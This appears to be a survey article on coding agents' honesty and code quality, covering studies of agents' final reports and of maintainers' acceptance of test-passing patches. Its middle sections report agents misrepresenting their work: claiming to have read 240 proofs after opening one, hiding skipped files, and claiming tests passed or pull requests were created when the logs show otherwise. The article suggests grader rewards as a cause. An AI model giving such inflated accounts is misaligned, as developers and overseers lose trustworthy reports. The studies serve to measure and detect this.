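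| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The paper reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline. FaithDetector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 40% for the baseline.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the baseline missed. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The file hadn't existed before and the command had succeeded, but the detector required a later listing that showed it.

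Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The test also counts only claims already extracted from the reports, so the detector may miss more in practice. The detector can compare a claim only with what the agent recorded. If the agent says the tables now exist but never restarted the server, the detector can flag the claim as unsupported, but it can't determine whether the tables exist.

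### Claiming to have read 240 proofs after opening one

SWE-chat sessions involve many kinds of work, so each claim needs a different check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests a claim that software can check the same way every time, that the agent has read the files it was supposed to review. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Each of the main models can handle all the files for a task at once. The instructions also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

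Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. A file counts as *touched* if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This rule is lenient, since an agent that sees one line of a thousand-line file gets credit for the whole file. In runs where the agent hadn't touched every file, a judge model read the final report and assigned it one of three labels. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to count how many the reports missed.

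| Label | Meaning | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw at least one line of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Admission | The agent skipped files, and its report discloses this | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Omission | The agent skipped files, and its report neither discloses this nor explicitly claims a full reading | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | The agent skipped files that its report claims it read in full | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

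Agents therefore skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the runs. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims *misleading*. Together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported having read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but misleading, because it left out that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

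Models differ in how they mislead, so a comparison depends on whether it counts omissions.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of the three models, but its reports were misleading in 76% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

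Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. They missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the right lines, not because they made the false claim. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and fewer than 2% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed defects even more often, partly because many of those runs were in the proof task, where defects were hardest to find, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

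The useful number for a developer is the share of complete-review claims that were false, which was at least 53%. False claims came from 409 agents, and at most 366 agents could have made the claim truthfully, because only that many touched every file.

The researchers also tested six of the models with and without *subagents*, helper agents that each take on part of the work. When agents had to use subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which the researchers take as evidence that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. However, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the share of *all* reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%. The share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 50% to 70%. A developer who can't tell which reviews are incomplete is therefore better off with subagents.

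These rates don't apply to coding agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The judge model gave consistent verdicts when it reread the same reports, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

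Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the misleading reports, because a grader who sees only a convincing report may reward it more than an honest account of partial work. Lang and colleagues' theory describes this situation, but the experiment doesn't test whether it explains the reports. OpenAI has attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were misleading in 93.6% of the incomplete runs.

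### Accurate reports of agents that don't work

A report can also match everything in the agent's records and still give the wrong impression of the result. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building new agents from a written request, adding features to existing agents and improving existing agents' performance. In the building tasks, the coding agent could try its work on two sample cases, and the researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden ones.

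The new agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Yet only 6 of the 42 final reports on building tasks (14%) and 3 of the 19 on performance-improvement tasks claimed that work was complete when the coding agent's own records contradicted this. The rates were low partly because the records themselves often looked good. Eleven building runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the sample cases, but their products averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones. If an agent accurately reports that it passed its two sample cases, comparing the report with its records won't reveal that the product fails on nearly everything else.

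Researchers gave five coding agents the same ten tasks, which involved adding features to an agent, and 33 of the 50 runs delivered something. The records contradicted nine of the coding agents' reports, all of which claimed completion, but none that admitted partial failure. In 13 of the 33 runs, the modified agent also reported results that its own logs or saved data contradicted.

### Why the rates differ

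| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim, in real sessions | 37% of reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims, in real sessions | 21% of claims |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims that a judge model found unsupported, in real sessions | 35% of claims |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete reading, in demanding reviews | 36% of runs |
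| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, in demanding reviews | 80% of incomplete runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Contradicted claims of completion, in building tasks | 14% of reports |

Three of these rates are close to 36% by coincidence. A report with six claims has six chances to contain a false one, so a rate per report is normally higher than a rate per claim. Yang and colleagues' data give 37% per report and 21% per claim (484 unfaithful claims among the 2,356 in the detector's test). Leaving out the complete reviews, as the 80% figure does, also raises the rate without any change in the agents' behavior. The rates of false success in customer service vary for the same reason.

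The two per-claim rates from real sessions should be easier to reconcile, because both come from SWE-chat. The 35% relies on a judge model, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. For each of 99 claims that their matching rules couldn't place, they searched the session's log for a supporting action without seeing the model's verdict.

| Reading by hand | Judge model: supported | Judge model: unsupported |
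|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge model approved 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported, a false approval rate of 59%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185. Some of the unsupported claims were easy to refute. In one report, the agent said all tests had passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log contained no command that would have done so.

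Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. When the judge wrongly links a claim to an action, the report looks more complete than it is, so the judge's leniency doesn't undermine their omission figure in the same way.

The 35% may be too low, and Yang and colleagues' 21% is lower still, but the two studies define support differently. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a claim as unsupported if nothing in the log backed it up. In one case, an agent reported modifying 39 files, but the log showed only a handful of edits and no way to check the number. Yang and colleagues left a claim unresolved if the records couldn't settle it, and they didn't judge a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's stricter standard suits developers who want proof before merging code, but Yang and colleagues' is better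 for estimating how often agents say something wrong.

Model developers also track these failures. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (published reports on a model's abilities and risks) include a score for "false completion claims" and report that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but this refers to a different behavior, following instructions to assert things it knows are false. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instructions.

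## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Coding agents sometimes claim that tests passed when they never ran them, but even a real pass shows only that the code does what the tests check. AI developers still rely heavily on tests to measure their models' coding ability. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes to their projects. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

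### A real bug and two sets of tests

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how a task works:

1. The agent receives the project's code as it stood before a developer fixed the problem, and the *issue*, the text in which someone reported it.
2. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.
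3. Software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and must now pass, which is evidence that the patch solves the problem. The other set already passed and must still pass, which is evidence that the patch hasn't damaged anything else.

Test results are a proxy for whether software is usable. Tests cover only the behavior their writers thought of, and they don't show whether the next developer can understand the code.

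### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one of Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with a real pull request, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

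The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that had originally solved these problems. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them years earlier, yet the four maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably due to taste or changes in standards.

METR allows for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68%. Its published results imply that, of every 100 attempts by the five models, 57.6 passed the tests and maintainers accepted 22.7, a gap of 34.9 points. If maintainers accept only 68 of every 100 patches that are good enough to merge, then 22.7 acceptances correspond to

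22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4

patches that are good enough. The adjusted gap is therefore 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points. That is 42% of the patches that passed the tests, which METR describes as "roughly half". Without the adjustment it would be 61%.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge good AI-written patches as strictly as good human ones. It also depends on only 47 patches, so the true human rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect either a strict reviewer or a strict project.

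METR also converted the scores into a *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

### Why maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers could choose one of these as the main reason:

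- *Core functionality:* the patch didn't solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- *Damage to other code:* the patch broke something else in the project.
- *Code quality:* the patch was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch with poor code quality may still work for users, so a rejection doesn't always mean that broken software passed the tests. The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

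METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, since nothing they accepted went into their projects, and they reviewed old code without the automated checks they normally use. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

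### A newer benchmark with maintainers' criteria

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects set the tasks and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that fails any requirement classed as a *blocker* scores zero. Other patches are scored on the weighted criteria they meet.

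In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output can't catch this. But if a developer later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, meaning a problem that must be fixed before the code is merged.

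In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The share of mergeable patches is at least as high as these scores and may be well above them, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for smaller faults.

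The scores also can't be compared with METR's 33%, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and made no adjustment for how often maintainers reject human work. Programs and language models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the patches. FrontierCode therefore shows that the best models still fall short of standards that maintainers wrote, but it doesn't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

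### Tests that reject valid code

Tests can also fail a patch that works. SWE-Bench Pro resembles SWE-bench Verified but has longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4%).

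Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Lu and colleagues give as examples an exact error message or function name, which a developer could reasonably have chosen differently. Other instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behavior. All of these problems cause false rejections. The audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

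If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, but the model probably also inferred some unstated requirements from the surrounding code or reproduced the published solution from its training data. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

The share of tasks with overly strict tests depends on how serious the problem must be to count. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of judge models flagged overly strict tests in 23% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The panel rated the problem as significant in only 39 of the 500 Verified tasks (8%) and 115 of the 731 Pro tasks (16%). The 8% fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of Verified tasks have flaws of some kind.

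Overly strict tests would make METR's gap look too large, because METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for that rate hardly changed METR's results.

### Merged without a measurement

Maintainers also judge code before anyone uses it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claimed speed-up, six made no significant difference, and three made the software slower.

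Fourteen of the 30 patches also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One altered a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, so that a blocked client could get through when more than 1,024 clients were active. None of the patches' own tests covered the inputs that revealed these changes.

The tests that came with the patches often didn't help judge speed either. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the original code, they passed there too. One agent's speed test allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took 0.041 milliseconds before the patch. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring an agent's tests to fail on the original code.

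Qi and colleagues chose merged patches that changed a test and that they could run, so 18 in 30 isn't an estimate for all merged patches. They also re-ran 23 rejected patches, and the claimed speed-up held in 6. Those 6 may have been wrongly rejected, although a maintainer can have good reasons to refuse faster code, such as that it is harder to maintain.

Whether a patch is accepted also depends on who submits it. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change 14 minutes later with another contributor's approval. METR avoided some of this problem by not telling maintainers who had written each patch.

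### What happens after merging

Several studies have followed merged AI-written code for weeks or months. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged change, and used a judge model to confirm that each was a repair. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted *reverts*, which undo an earlier change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects.

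| Study | What it counted | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Merged changes followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The first comparison is probably the most direct because it links each fix to the change that needed it. Within the same projects, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Of the pull requests that fixed an agent's work, 70% came from the same agent. However, the changes date from the first half of 2025, and today's agents are much stronger.

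The revert figures are harder to interpret. Kraishan searched for later changes to the same file whose messages indicated a revert, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work. Many of the Codex changes also came from projects that weren't in the human sample. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had revert rates close to the human one.

Xia and Miller found no clear difference overall in how long agents' and humans' lines of code lasted, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than humans'. Agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This is consistent with reviewers catching mistakes, though maintainers who skip review may be careless in other ways.

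The results of these comparisons depend on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones, but only 3 of the 22 did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human-written code. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of each later change.

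A fix rate of about 4% is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers would refuse 42% of test-passing patches. The follow-up studies cover only changes that projects had accepted, and developers don't file bug fixes for code that works but is hard to read.

None of these studies recorded outages, lost data or other harm to users, and there is little public evidence on whether merged AI-written code causes more such harm than human-written code. A bug that users tolerate and nobody fixes doesn't appear in any of the three measures in the table.
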